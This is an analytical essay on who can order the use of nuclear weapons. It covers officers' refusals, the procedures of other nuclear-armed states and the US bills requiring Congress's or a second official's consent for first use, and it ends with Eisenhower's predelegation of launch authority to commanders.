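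Their objection seems stronger than Kehler's reassurance as an argument about how to design a system. It does not mean that an officer should carry out a monstrous order. A country can want its officers to refuse such an order and still think it reckless to have no other protection.

### The people who did not refuse

Famous refusals give a misleading idea of how often people refuse. Arkhipov and Petrov are well known because they held back and the disaster did not happen. An estimate of how reliable such people are would have to count everyone who faced a wrongful order or a false alarm, including those who went along with it. No such count is possible for a president's order to launch nuclear weapons, because none of the thousands of officers who have served in launch bunkers has ever received a real one.

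On 27 October 1962, the day that made Arkhipov famous, other people showed less restraint than their superiors wanted. Two Soviet generals in Cuba ordered the shooting down of an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's approval, and the American chiefs of staff assumed that Moscow had deliberately escalated. John Peterson, a lieutenant on one of the destroyers hunting B-59, recalled that his crew resented their orders to use only practice depth charges. They packed hand grenades into toilet-roll tubes, which held the pins down until the cardboard fell apart, so that the grenades exploded next to the submarine's hull. These grenades may have caused some of the blasts that helped convince Savitsky he was at war.

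Even a high rate of refusal among launch crews might not prevent a launch. Suppose each Minuteman officer had an even chance of refusing, independently of the others. A crew would then vote to launch only a quarter of the time, but the chance that a squadron gets the two votes it needs from its five crews is

1 − 0.75⁵ − 5 × 0.25 × 0.75⁴ ≈ 37%.

The United States has nine such squadrons, so the chance that at least one would launch is about 98%. Officers who shared the same doubts would be more likely to refuse together. Replacing them with machines would remove even this chance of refusal. A single officer at the Pentagon command centre who delayed the order before it went out could have more effect than half the launch officers in the country could.

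## How other nuclear-armed states divide the decision

American officers who question an order have no formal say in it. Several other nuclear-armed states reportedly give a second person a formal role in the order. Wellerstein compared these arrangements by asking who can start an order and who must agree before it is valid. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) describes the procedures of all nine nuclear-armed states in more detail. Governments keep most of this secret, so the table also includes a judgement of how much outsiders know. The table leaves out the United States and North Korea. North Korean law reserves the order for the supreme leader.

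| State | Who can start an order | Who else must agree | How certain this is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | The president, possibly others | The defence minister, the chief of the General Staff, or both | Low: the accounts conflict and are old |
| France | The president | Possibly the head of the president's military staff | High for the president, low for the general |
| Britain | The prime minister | Nobody | Fairly high |
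| Israel | Probably the prime minister | The defence minister or another minister | Low: mainly one former leader's statement |
| India | The prime minister | Nobody, though a council of ministers advises | Moderate: the official wording is ambiguous |
| Pakistan | A council under the prime minister | A majority of the council, preferably all of it | Moderate for the rules, low for the practice |
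| China | Xi Jinping | A second body, which Xi also heads | Moderate for the rules, low for the practice |

### Checking an order or agreeing to it

Outsiders often can't tell whether a second person's code expresses consent or only proves that the order is genuine.

According to Wellerstein, the French president has half of the codes that unlock the weapons, and the general who heads the president's personal military staff has the other half. Wellerstein infers that the general must concur, but is unsure whether the general could also initiate an order. Lewis and Tertrais say that the general enters a code to authenticate the order, and that the president does not have to consult anyone. Both accounts rely on a 2016 book that Tertrais wrote with the journalist Jean Guisnel, so they do not independently confirm each other. A general who withheld the code could presumably delay an order, but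 that would not make the refusal legitimate.

British officials say that only the prime minister can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Two senior officials, one civilian and one military, authenticate the order. The historian Peter Hennessy surmised that the chief of the defence staff also had to add a set of codes, but former officials vigorously denied this to Lewis and Tertrais. Wellerstein adds that Britain has avoided giving the military a veto, to keep control in civilian hands.

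Since 1972 each British prime minister has also written four *letters of last resort*, one for the commander of each missile submarine, in case an attack destroys the government. Past prime ministers could order the commander to retaliate, order the commander not to, leave the choice to the commander's judgment, or place the submarine under allied command. A prime minister who picks either of the first two options decides alone, before knowing who will attack or why. Leaving the choice to the commander is a form of predelegation, although other officers on board must still help fire the missiles.

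Britain's letters of last resort reduce the benefit of a decapitation strike because an enemy who doesn't know what they contain has to allow for retaliation, even if the prime minister has forbidden it. The prime minister can also secretly name up to three ministers as nuclear deputies, who would take over in a set order. Several people might therefore make the decision, but Britain doesn't require any two of them to agree.

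### Russia's three briefcases

Since 1985, the leaders in Moscow have had briefcases called Chegets for authorising a nuclear strike. The president and the defence minister reportedly have one each, and the chief of the General Staff, the country's most senior officer, probably has a third. Wellerstein reports that at least two of the three must authorise a strike, but says it is unknown whether the president must be one of them. Lewis and Tertrais say all three prepare the permission together. Russia's 2014 military doctrine mentions only the president.

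If any two of the three are enough, the minister and the general could order a strike without the president. That would help Russia retaliate after losing its leader, which is also the purpose of its last-resort Perimeter system, but it would let two subordinates start a nuclear war. If all three must agree, either subordinate could block the president, and an enemy might prevent retaliation by killing any one of them. If the president needs only one of the other two to agree, a bad order would be stopped only if both refused.

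Recent accounts of joint consent also rely on older evidence. Arceneaux repeated the three-person version in 2023, citing Lewis and Tertrais, who had relied on a 2003 book by Valery Yarynich, a specialist in Russian command systems. Bruce Blair described a similar procedure from before 1991, in which the president and the defence minister sent separate codes and the chief of the General Staff combined them with a third. Nobody has publicly confirmed that President Vladimir Putin still uses it.

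The briefcases may also matter less than their fame suggests. Lewis and Tertrais call them neither necessary nor sufficient for a launch, because the General Staff holds the launch codes. They also ask whether Dmitry Medvedev, president from 2008 to 2012, could have ordered a strike without the approval of Putin, then his prime minister. If he could not, a strike needed Putin's consent even though no rule required it, and Medvedev was the weaker of the two despite his formal authority.

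### Israel's two ministers and India's council

The best evidence of a rule that two politicians must agree comes from Israel, which has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons. Cohen (2019), in *Israel's NC3 Profile*, cites an interview in which Ehud Barak, a former prime minister and defence minister, said that two people must make all key decisions about Israel's "strategic means", a euphemism for its nuclear weapons. They are usually the prime minister and the defence minister. When the prime minister holds both posts, as has often happened, another minister who knows the procedures must take the second role.

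Cohen warns that nothing is firmly known about Israel's present system, but its history suggests that the defence minister can be a real counterweight to the prime minister. In June 1967, just before the Six-Day War, political pressure forced Prime Minister Levi Eshkol to hand the defence ministry to Moshe Dayan. Israel assembled its first nuclear devices during the same crisis. Since Eshkol had been forced to appoint Dayan, he could hardly have dismissed him for disagreeing.

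Six years later, the defence minister was the one who needed restraining. On 7 October 1973, a day after Egypt and Syria attacked, Dayan reportedly asked Prime Minister Golda Meir to let him ready nuclear weapons for a possible demonstration. Other ministers urged her to refuse, and she did. Yet some evidence suggests that officials moved nuclear components to air bases that day, possibly on Dayan's initiative, and Cohen could not establish whether Meir knew. A rule that two people must agree to use a weapon may therefore still let one of them prepare it for use alone.

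As another safeguard at the time, an Israeli civilian agency kept the nuclear components apart from the military's aircraft and missiles. Preparing a weapon therefore probably took hours, which gave ministers time to deliberate. It is unclear whether Israel can keep the same separation on its submarines, which outsiders widely believe now carry some of its nuclear weapons.

India has a more elaborate structure on paper but probably a weaker check. Its Political Council consists of the prime minister, the national security adviser and, reportedly, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs, home affairs and finance. A 2017 military doctrine describes the council as the only body that can decide on nuclear issues, but adds that the ultimate decision to authorise use "rests solely with the prime minister". Under that wording, the other members can only advise. The political scientist Vipin Narang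 has suggested that a prime minister may not be able to release the weapons in practice without the national security adviser, who links the council to the forces, but the prime minister chooses that adviser.

Lewis and Tertrais group Britain, India, Israel and Pakistan as parliamentary systems, in which they think one person would not decide alone, whatever the law says. This seems to overstate how far the decision is shared in Britain and India, given what they report about each. They also find little evidence that adversaries consider these systems less credible than presidential ones. That somewhat weakens the deterrence argument for sole authority, although an adversary may not know enough about another state's procedures to be reassured by them.

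### China: one man at the head of both bodies

In China, the leaders of two bodies must authorise any use of nuclear weapons, and even a higher alert, Cunningham (2019) reports in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People’s Republic of China*. These are the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's highest political authority. Xi Jinping heads both. As Wellerstein points out, this works the same way as sole authority, and a state that creates two roles as a check should not let one person hold both.

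The other members of the commission and the Standing Committee might still restrain Xi if each body decided as a group. Lewis and Tertrais thought this unlikely in 2019. Because Xi was the only civilian on the commission, they expected him to decide alone, perhaps after a formal consultation with the Standing Committee. But the commission had six other members, who knew the forces and could have argued with him.

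Almost all the generals on China's Central Military Commission have now been removed. Asia Society's *IBB Elite Politics* (2026) lists the removals of Li Shangfu in 2023, Miao Hua in 2024 and He Weidong in 2025. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the country's top general, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the Joint Staff Department, according to CSIS's *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military*. The legislature formally dismissed both men from the state commission on 28 August, as Caixin Global reported in *China Removes Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli From Top Military Posts* (2026).

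That left Xi and one general, Zhang Shengmin, who also helps oversee discipline in the armed forces. The party promoted Zhang to the Politburo in October, according to NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026). It announced no one to fill the five vacancies, according to ABC Color's *China eleva al Politburó al único militar que permanece junto a Xi* (2026), and will not choose a new leadership until the second half of 2027.

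With these removals, Xi has lost most of the senior officers who might have told him that an order was a mistake. The removals probably did not abolish a veto, since there is no good evidence that the generals had one. Zhang Shengmin has seen five colleagues removed in three years. The official charges concerned violations of discipline and law, not disputes over nuclear orders, but the removals may still make officers reluctant to contradict Xi.

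The smaller commission could also make retaliation less certain. China has no known procedure for replacing a leader who suddenly dies, and Cunningham found no evidence that commanders have been authorized in advance to launch nuclear weapons. The commission now has only one vice chairman who might claim to be in charge, down from two in 2019.

Xi may soon have less time to consult anyone. Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, judges that China is probably adopting an "early warning counterstrike" posture, which would let it retaliate before an attack lands. She does not know how much authority China would delegate or how it would verify a warning. Under this posture, Xi would have minutes to decide, and only one general remains on the Central Military Commission for him to consult.

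### Pakistan: a general who is hard to dismiss

Pakistan comes closest to deciding by committee vote. Under a 2010 law, its National Command Authority consists of the prime minister, four other ministers and four senior officers. Members try to reach a consensus, but a retired general who ran the nuclear programme said in 2008 that a majority would be enough. Four officers voting together would need to persuade only one minister. Lewis and Tertrais suspect that the military would make the actual decision and want civilians to share responsibility for it.

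In November 2025, Pakistan's 27th constitutional amendment strengthened the army's position. The army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, became chief of defence forces, with formal command over the navy and air force. The amendment also abolished the post of chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee and created a commander of the National Strategic Command, who runs the nuclear forces and must come from the army, according to RANE's *Pakistan's New Constitutional Amendment Reforms the Military and Judiciary* (2025). The prime minister appoints this commander on Munir's recommendation, and no court can hear a challenge to an extension of the commander's term, according to The Express Tribune's *President signs Pakistan Armed Forces' amendment bills* (2025). Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) adds that Munir gained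 full command of the Strategic Plans Division, which manages the stockpile.

Commentators disagreed about what this meant. The Indian outlet The Wire concluded in *How the 27th Amendment Shifts Pakistan Army's Military Control Over Nuclear Weapons* that Munir now had total authority over the weapons. A commentary in Asia Times argued instead that the prime minister still chaired the National Command Authority and that amendments to the 2010 law would leave central control unchanged.

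The commentary is right about who has formal authority to use nuclear weapons, but it understates the change. Three of the four officers on the council were the heads of the army, navy and air force, and the army chief, Munir, now commands the other two. The fourth was the chairman, whose post the amendment abolished. The officers' votes may never have been very independent, but they are less so now, and the people who would carry out an order answer to Munir.

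Parliament needs a two-thirds majority to remove Munir, and he has lifelong immunity from prosecution, according to *Pakistan Army*, a briefing by the European Union's asylum agency. He can therefore refuse a prime minister and expect to keep his post. A prime minister who refuses Munir has less reason to expect the same, because the army has seized power before, most recently in 1999. The civilian prime minister chairs the council but may be the person least able to refuse.

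### Refusing and keeping the post

Requiring a second person's consent adds an independent check only if that person can refuse and keep their post. Ministers whom the leader appoints and dismisses usually cannot. In Russia, the president can replace the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, so even a firm rule that all three must agree might not stop a determined president.

Suppose that nine out of ten possible ministers would refuse a reckless order, and that their decisions are independent. A leader who has to accept the first answer gets consent 10% of the time. If the leader can dismiss a minister who refuses and try again, up to three times, all four ministers must refuse to block the order. The chance that at least one agrees is

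1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%.

A leader who chooses ministers for their loyalty will do better than that, and may never have to dismiss anyone.

Ministers whom the leader can dismiss are still of some use. They can catch a forged order, or delay a drunk or enraged leader until the mood passes. Dismissing someone during a crisis also takes time and may alert others in the government. With missiles in the air, a leader might have no time to find a replacement, and a minister who expects a nuclear war has little reason to worry about being fired. These ministers are weakest as a check on first use, because a leader planning it could spend weeks replacing people who object.

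A second person whom the leader cannot remove will not necessarily have good judgement, as Pakistan's case suggests, and may be a rival with ambitions of their own. Israel's coalition governments may offer a compromise, since the prime minister can dismiss a defence minister from another party but might lose the government by doing so. That protection disappears when the prime minister is also defence minister and the second role goes to a loyal minister from the same party.

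## Proposals to require a second person's or Congress's consent in the United States

Reformers have variously proposed giving the defense secretary, the attorney general, the vice president, or members of Congress a part in the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president can dismiss the first two but not the others. Most of the proposals cover only first use, because the president then doesn't have to decide quickly in response to an incoming missile.

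### The main proposals

In 1972 Representative Ron Dellums introduced a bill that would have required the president to get Congress's authorisation before using nuclear weapons first. In 1975 Jeremy Stone, the president of the Federation of American Scientists, suggested requiring the consent of a smaller group. In the wording Wellerstein quotes, the president would need "the assent of a majority" of a committee made up of the party leaders in both chambers and the senior member from each party on five committees that deal with defence, foreign affairs and atomic energy. That makes fourteen posts, so eight people could permit a strike.

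Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu revived the idea of requiring the whole Congress's consent in January 2017, days after Donald Trump first took office. Markey said he was acting because Trump had suggested he would consider nuclear attacks on terrorists (Tamkin, 2017, *Lawmakers Introduce Bill Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons*). They introduced the latest version in January 2025, as S. 192 in the Senate and H.R. 669 in the House. The Senate bill, the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), would ban federal spending on a first-use strike unless Congress has passed a declaration of war "that expressly authorizes such strike", so an ordinary declaration would not be enough. The bill counts a nuclear attack as first use unless the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff have confirmed to the president "that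 there has been a nuclear strike" on the United States, its territories or its allies.

Representative Scott Peters proposed a milder rule in May 2025. His bill, H.R. 3564, *The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), would require the defense secretary to certify that the president's decision to strike first is "valid and legal". The secretary would send the certificate to five leaders of Congress no more than seven days before the strike, but they would not vote on it. The requirement would not apply if Congress had declared war, if the strike answered a nuclear attack on the United States or an ally, or in a "launch-on-warning scenario".

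Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, who objected to relying on officers to disobey, proposed in November 2017 that two officials certify a nuclear launch order. The defense secretary would confirm that the order was valid, meaning that it came from the president, and the attorney general would confirm that it was legal. Either could delegate this task. Knight-Boyle notes that these requirements would not apply "under conditions of enemy attack". Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, considered this one of the strongest proposals for adding people, partly because it would help guard against hackers faking a presidential order. But he thought the attorney general would approve orders automatically unless lawyers settled firm guidelines in advance.

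Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, would require two other people to consent to every nuclear order, including retaliation. These would be whoever stood first and second in line to replace the president, usually the vice president and the House speaker. If the president could not reach them within a reasonable time in a crisis, the president would regain sole authority.

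Steven Andreasen and Anthony Lake, the former White House officials who warned about Trump in the Los Angeles Times in June 2026, asked Congress to at least require the president to consult its leaders before using nuclear weapons first. They would allow exceptions for a declared war and for defeating a "truly imminent" nuclear attack. They also want this administration, or more realistically the next one, to make a practice of consulting a few senior cabinet members and legislators before any nuclear strike, when possible. The people consulted could object but not stop the order.

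### Four situations

The table applies each proposal's wording to four situations. "Binds" means someone other than the president could lawfully stop the strike. The conventional war in the third column is undeclared, because Congress has not declared war since the Second World War.

| Proposal | Unprovoked order in peacetime | Conventional war going badly | Warning of attack that may be false | Confirmed attack, some consenting officials dead |
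|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone's committee | Binds | Binds | Probably binds, but there is no time for a vote | Does not bind |
| Markey and Lieu | Binds | Binds | Binds until two officials confirm a strike | Does not bind, provided both officials or their successors can confirm the attack |
| Peters | Binds | Binds, unless a missile is heading for the United States or an ally | Does not bind | Does not bind |
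| Betts and Waxman | Binds | Unclear: the enemy may already be attacking | Probably does not bind | Does not bind |
| Gronlund, Wright and Fetter | Binds | Binds | Binds if the president can reach both people in time | Lapses if the president cannot reach them |
| Andreasen and Lake | Consultation only | Consultation only | Probably no duty to consult | No duty to consult |

Every proposal except the consultation rule would let someone stop an unprovoked order in peacetime, but General Kehler thought this the least likely case. The former Joint Staff official Greg Weaver worried more about a president who became erratic during a war, when the wording of the exceptions matters a good deal. Betts and Waxman's exception for "enemy attack" might cover any war in which the enemy is shooting back. Peters's exception for launch on warning applies when sensors detect "a missile" on course for the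 territory of the United States or an ally, and it does not require the missile to be nuclear. The bill counts NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia as allies. In a war with Iran, a conventional missile aimed at Turkey could therefore free the president from needing a certificate. Adding the word "nuclear" might not help much, because sensors cannot detect what kind of warhead a missile carries.

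The Markey-Lieu bill is the strictest in wartime because it would ban the first use of nuclear weapons in any undeclared war. Knight-Boyle criticises it for not accounting for a president who is already at war and thinks a nuclear strike is necessary. But a president losing a conventional war has some of the strongest reasons to gamble on a nuclear strike, so an exception for presidents already at war would remove much of the bill's protection.

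The bill never mentions launch on warning but would also prohibit it, because nobody can confirm a nuclear strike while the missiles are still in the air. Peters's bill instead exempts launch on warning, so it would not prevent a launch in response to a false alarm.

The consent of the vice president and the speaker of the House could help with a false alarm if they joined the emergency conference, but Blair gives reason to doubt that they would. In exercises and real incidents over the previous decade, these conferences often began without key advisers because officers had failed to notify them in time. Sometimes no adviser joined, leaving the president with only the head of Strategic Command. If officers cannot reliably reach the defense secretary, they may well fail to reach the speaker, and the president would again decide alone.

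### Limiting a commander in chief

Knight-Boyle thinks that giving another official a veto over the president's use of the armed forces would probably be unconstitutional, and that limiting the president's command in wartime could also raise serious constitutional problems. Supporters of the Markey-Lieu bill answer that first use starts a nuclear war, and that the Constitution gives Congress the sole power to declare war. A backgrounder from Rep. Scott Peters's office, *HR 3564 “Nuclear First Strike Security Act of 2025”*, argues more modestly that Congress has room to involve itself because the Constitution does not define the powers of a commander in chief.

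Blair thought Congress had considerable legal standing to prohibit first use, but he found it debatable whether Congress could dictate the chain of command inside the executive branch. If he was right, the stricter Markey-Lieu bill is easier to defend constitutionally than the milder proposals that require a cabinet member's consent. No court has settled the question, and a court would be very unlikely to have time to do so before a launch.

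A president might also ignore the law. The present administration has said of some recent defence statutes that it does not believe Congress has the authority to limit its power, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. In 2026 both chambers adopted a resolution directing Trump to withdraw American forces from hostilities with Iran, but the Pentagon continued the war, according to a letter from campaigners covered in the Orlando Advocate's *Civil Society Groups to House*. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, then proposed to sue the administration, according to Common Dreams' *As Trump Ignores War Powers Votes, Groups Urge Congress to Sue*.

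That resolution never went to the president for signature, so a statute would have more legal force. The journalist David Sirota, in *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World*, also argues that the Markey-Lieu bill would work through officers as much as through the president. An officer who received a first-strike order could refuse it unless shown proof that Congress had authorised it.

This seems the best reply to the claim that such a law would be useless. Officers may now presume that an order is lawful, and to question one they would have to judge for themselves whether the strike was proportionate. Finding out whether Congress has declared war is much easier. A few senior officers could also stop a launch order by refusing to send it, whereas stopping a war takes the continuing cooperation of the whole executive branch. Still, government lawyers might tell those officers that the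 statute was unconstitutional, and the officers would then have to decide which lawyers to believe.

### Delay, allies and dead officials

Blair doubted that Congress could approve a strike in time if a country such as North Korea were about to launch. Knight-Boyle adds that even a certificate could cause delay while officials argued about whether the rule applied. Wellerstein warns that just trying to get Congress's agreement could cause an international crisis.

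Supporters can reply that the president could still retaliate after a confirmed attack, and that most decisions about first use allow time for consultation. Blair wanted consultation to begin before a crisis. He proposed a law requiring the defense secretary to tell congressional leaders about changes that brought nuclear war plans closer to use, so that they could involve the whole Congress in the debate if necessary. But none of this helps when an attack is imminent and a first strike could prevent it. Under the Markey-Lieu bill, the United States would then have to rely on conventional weapons, or absorb the attack and retaliate.

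Wellerstein thinks nobody who proposes these bills expects Congress to authorise first use, and calls the bills "No First Use wolves packaged in sheep's clothing". If he is right, their supporters would care less about delaying first use than about almost always preventing it.

The effect on allies is a stronger objection. Dumbacher writes that countries under American nuclear protection want the United States to remain willing to use nuclear weapons against an enemy that does them extreme damage. If they lost confidence in that promise, some might build their own nuclear weapons. The Markey-Lieu bill would still let the president answer a nuclear strike on an ally, but carrying out a threat to use nuclear weapons against an overwhelming conventional invasion would require Congress's consent.

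Joe Biden argued in January 2017 that the United States could deter non-nuclear threats by other means, and that its nuclear arsenal should serve only to deter nuclear attack and, if necessary, retaliate against it. As president, he chose not to make this change, and his administration's strategy kept a wider role for nuclear weapons, including achieving American objectives "if deterrence fails". His choice does not prove that he was wrong in 2017, but Congress would face the same difficulty in narrowing the arsenal's role.

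The deterrence objection is much weaker when applied to retaliation. Lewis and Tertrais found little evidence that adversaries regard shared control as less credible, and most of the American proposals let the president answer a confirmed attack alone. Wellerstein points out that existing codes and two-person rules already complicate a launch, and the United States adopted them despite similar fears.

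A rule that always required a second person's consent would make a decapitation strike more tempting, and Knight-Boyle warns that illness or disagreement could also leave the country unable to respond to an attack. Gronlund, Wright and Fetter would return authority to the president if the others whose consent is required were dead or could not be reached. But this gives a president who expects the speaker of the House to refuse a reason to claim that nobody could reach the speaker. Officers in the command centre, not the president, should probably decide whether the speaker is unreachable.

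Markey and Lieu's bill defines a nuclear strike as first use unless the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have both confirmed an enemy attack. If a missile killed the secretary, retaliation might legally count as first use until someone took over the job. Congress could fix this drafting problem by naming deputies who could confirm an attack, or by adopting Peters's exception for any response to a nuclear detonation.

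### What counts as first use

One awkward case Wellerstein describes is a terrorist nuclear bombing of an American city. Once the secretary and the chairman confirmed the attack, the Markey-Lieu bill would no longer restrict the president, and it does not require the president to target the group or country responsible. Peters defines first use more carefully, requiring the officials to confirm that the country the president wants to hit carried out the attack. But the exception for a strike "in response to a nuclear attack" does not require this, so the president might be able to retaliate against the wrong country without a certificate.

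If a small hostile state fired a single missile that broke up in flight, the secretary and chairman could disagree about whether "there has been a nuclear strike". Under Peters's bill, the president could launch alone while the missile was on course, but once it had failed without a detonation, the president would need the secretary to certify a strike before launching.

Better drafting, such as requiring officials to identify the attacker, could remove some of these problems but not all, because a warning of attack is always uncertain. But an unprovoked strike on a country at peace is first use under any of these definitions. So is a nuclear strike to rescue a failing conventional war, as long as the enemy has used no nuclear weapons and has none in the air. The difficulty of the borderline cases is a weak reason to leave these clear ones to one person.

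### Choosing the second person

Knight-Boyle makes two objections to giving the defense secretary the decisive role. The secretary is unelected, so a veto over an elected president would be undemocratic. The president also appoints the secretary, who may therefore be unwilling to refuse. These are opposite faults, but a system could have both. A secretary could approve a reckless order from the president who appointed them and block a justified one out of fear.

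Under Peters's bill, a president could replace a secretary who refused to certify a strike and ask the successor to certify it. The certificate would also cover only whether the decision is valid and legal. Wellerstein doubts that legality is the right test, because the United States holds that the law of armed conflict permits many kinds of nuclear attack. A secretary who thought a legal strike disastrous would have no clear ground for withholding the certificate, nor would the attorney general under Betts and Waxman's proposal.

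Requiring the consent of the vice president and the speaker avoids most of these problems. Both are elected, the president can fire neither, and they could refuse a strike because they thought it unwise. They would usually differ more than two cabinet members would, particularly when the speaker belongs to the opposing party. The speaker might have partisan reasons to obstruct the president, although few politicians would want to be responsible for blocking a justified response to an attack. Including the speaker also strengthens the constitutional objection, since the speaker would be taking part in a military command.

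Congress may not be as cautious as reformers expect. Wellerstein cites a later analysis of Stone's committee, which found that Congress had often been willing to help presidents wage war and that some of its members were more warlike than the president. Under joint consent, those members could not launch a strike that the president opposed. The greater danger is that Congress would approve a strike in anger and then lose control of it. Blair noted that if a crisis dragged on or took an unexpected turn after Congress authorised a strike, the president could still make "a terribly bad call later". Congress could reduce that risk by making the authorisation expire early.

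### Giving the president more time

Blair thought more than one reform was needed. He wanted to limit first use and also to end launch on warning, because adding people to a decision does little good if they have only a few minutes to make it. He reported that in some situations the head of Strategic Command might have 30 seconds to brief the president, who would then have six minutes or less to decide. Officers call this pressure *jamming* the president. General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, said that planners had built a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack".

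Blair's solution was to get rid of the land-based missiles, which an enemy could destroy in their silos, and rely mainly on submarines, which can wait months for orders. He would also have spent more on protecting communications and on moving the president quickly to a safe command post. Former defense secretary William Perry, who also supported the Markey-Lieu bill, and arms control specialist Tom Collina would take the land-based missiles off alert and end the option to launch on warning. Knight-Boyle quotes their argument that deterrence does not require an immediate response, and that giving the president more time to decide makes the country less likely to blunder into nuclear war.

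Weaver objects to taking the missiles off alert for two reasons. First, engineers designed the Minuteman's guidance system to run all the time, and when crews switch it off for maintenance, it fairly often fails to restart or stops again soon afterwards. Nobody knows how many missiles would restart if the whole force were switched off. Second, he expects that if a crisis began while both American and Russian missiles were off alert, each country would race to restore its own, and whichever finished first might be tempted to strike while the other was still defenceless.

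These are good objections to switching the missiles off, but they do not apply to every way of ending launch on warning. The United States could leave the guidance systems running and adopt a firm rule against firing before a confirmed detonation. If it dismantled the missiles, as Blair wanted, it would have none in silos to race to restart. But it would also give up a part of its force that an enemy now has to plan to destroy, and Russia might not do the same.

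Weaver also thinks that launch on warning matters only in a surprise attack. In a crisis, the United States would send more submarines to sea and put bombers on alert, so the president would depend less on the land-based missiles and have less reason to fire them early. Knight-Boyle agrees that this makes sense but warns that an adversary could mistake the preparations for the start of an attack.

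Other proposals would also gain time. Under one, called *decide under attack*, the president would choose a response while the missiles were in flight but order the military not to carry it out until a set hour, which would leave time to discover a false alarm. Dumbacher thinks the military is unlikely to accept this because of its effects on deterrence and allies' confidence. Peter Feaver has suggested a missile defence good enough to let the president wait. Knight-Boyle objects that it would be expensive and hard to build, and that Russia and China could respond by building more missiles.

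More time would help a president who was trying to get the decision right, but it would do much less to stop one who wanted to strike first for bad reasons. By Blair's figures, two American submarines in the Pacific could fire about 200 warheads roughly 15 minutes after an order, even if every land-based missile were gone. Ending launch on warning and requiring consent for first use therefore address different dangers, and a country worried about both would need both reforms.

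### After the November 2026 elections

The war with Iran drew new attention to the bills, but they did not advance. On 30 October 2026 more than 200 organisations appealed to Congress over Trump's threats to use nuclear weapons against Iran. Back from the Brink, International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, and Physicians for Social Responsibility organised the appeal, according to Back from the Brink's *Sign-on letter on Trump's threats to use nuclear weapons against Iran* (2026). The statement, quoted in Common Dreams, lists five of Trump's threats from April to September and argues that Congress cannot dismiss them as idle, given how often he changes policy. "The US president should not have the unchecked authority to launch nuclear war," it says. It asks Congress to assert its power to declare war and "to make clear that it does not authorize or condone" nuclear use in Iran.

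Such a declaration would put Congress on record and might encourage officers to question an order, but it would not make a strike illegal in the way the Markey-Lieu bill would.

H.R. 669 was still in committee when PolicySoup's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* last tracked it. Common Dreams' *How to Get Mad King Trump's Tiny Fingers Off the Nuclear Button* reported 26 House cosponsors and no hearings. Peters's bill had two cosponsors. Democrats won both chambers by wide margins in November, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), and will control the committees from January. Any bill that has not passed by then expires, so Markey, Lieu and Peters will have to reintroduce theirs.

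A Democratic majority makes hearings more likely, and perhaps a vote, but it does not guarantee that a bill will pass. Democrats held the presidency and both chambers of Congress in 2021 and 2022 but did not pass the Markey-Lieu bill. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster.

Trump could also veto a bill that passed. Congress would then need two-thirds of those voting in each chamber to override him, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. Democrats would almost certainly need many Republican votes. Early in the Iran war, Senator Tim Kaine admitted he lacked a two-thirds majority for his resolution to restrict it, according to Straight Arrow News' *As Iran assault continues, Congress to vote*. Andreasen and Lake argue that a veto would strengthen the case for an override, because it would show that the president wanted the power to launch a nuclear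 attack without consulting anyone. This might embarrass some Republicans, but a president could just as easily say he was protecting the office and the country's deterrent.

Congress has more leverage over money the president has not yet received. Blair suggested withholding funds for new nuclear weapons until the executive branch reformed the launch procedure. A veto cannot force Congress to spend money, so a majority in one chamber could try this without any Republican support. The president would still have sole authority over weapons already in service while the two sides bargained.

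## Automatic retaliation and the pledges to keep humans in control

The bills before Congress would require more people to approve a nuclear strike, but fear of a decapitation strike, which would kill the leader or cut them off, pushes governments to make retaliation easier to order. The simplest remedy is to let somebody else order it if that happens. The United States gave that authority to a few military commanders. The Soviet Union built a system that could pass the authority to officers in a bunker, and considered letting a machine launch the missiles.

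### Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders

The National Security Council's *NSC 5602/1 Basic National Security Policy* (March 1956) opened the way for predelegation by letting the president authorise nuclear use in advance. The instructions President Eisenhower approved in 1959 covered the heads of the Strategic Air Command, European Command and Atlantic Command, among others. According to *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001), these commanders could use nuclear weapons only in response to a major attack, such as a submarine firing missiles at the United States or a large assault on American forces abroad. Their authority lasted only until they could reach the president or a successor.

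The rules gave commanders more freedom over the sea and sky than over Soviet territory. The table follows the National Security Archive's account, which draws on McGeorge Bundy's September 1964 summary for President Johnson.

| Situation | Did the commander have to try to reach the president? | Permitted targets |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers or submarines about to attack the United States | No | The bombers or submarines themselves |
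| Soviet attack on American forces abroad | Yes, as far as the safety of the command allowed | The attacking forces, but not Soviet territory |
| Soviet strategic attack on the United States | Yes, as far as the safety of the command allowed | Soviet territory |

Burr points out that the instructions for forces abroad mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks. If Soviet-led troops had overrun American forces in West Germany using only conventional weapons, the American commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first. The instructions therefore also allowed a general to begin a nuclear war, although defenders of predelegation usually present it as a way to guarantee retaliation.

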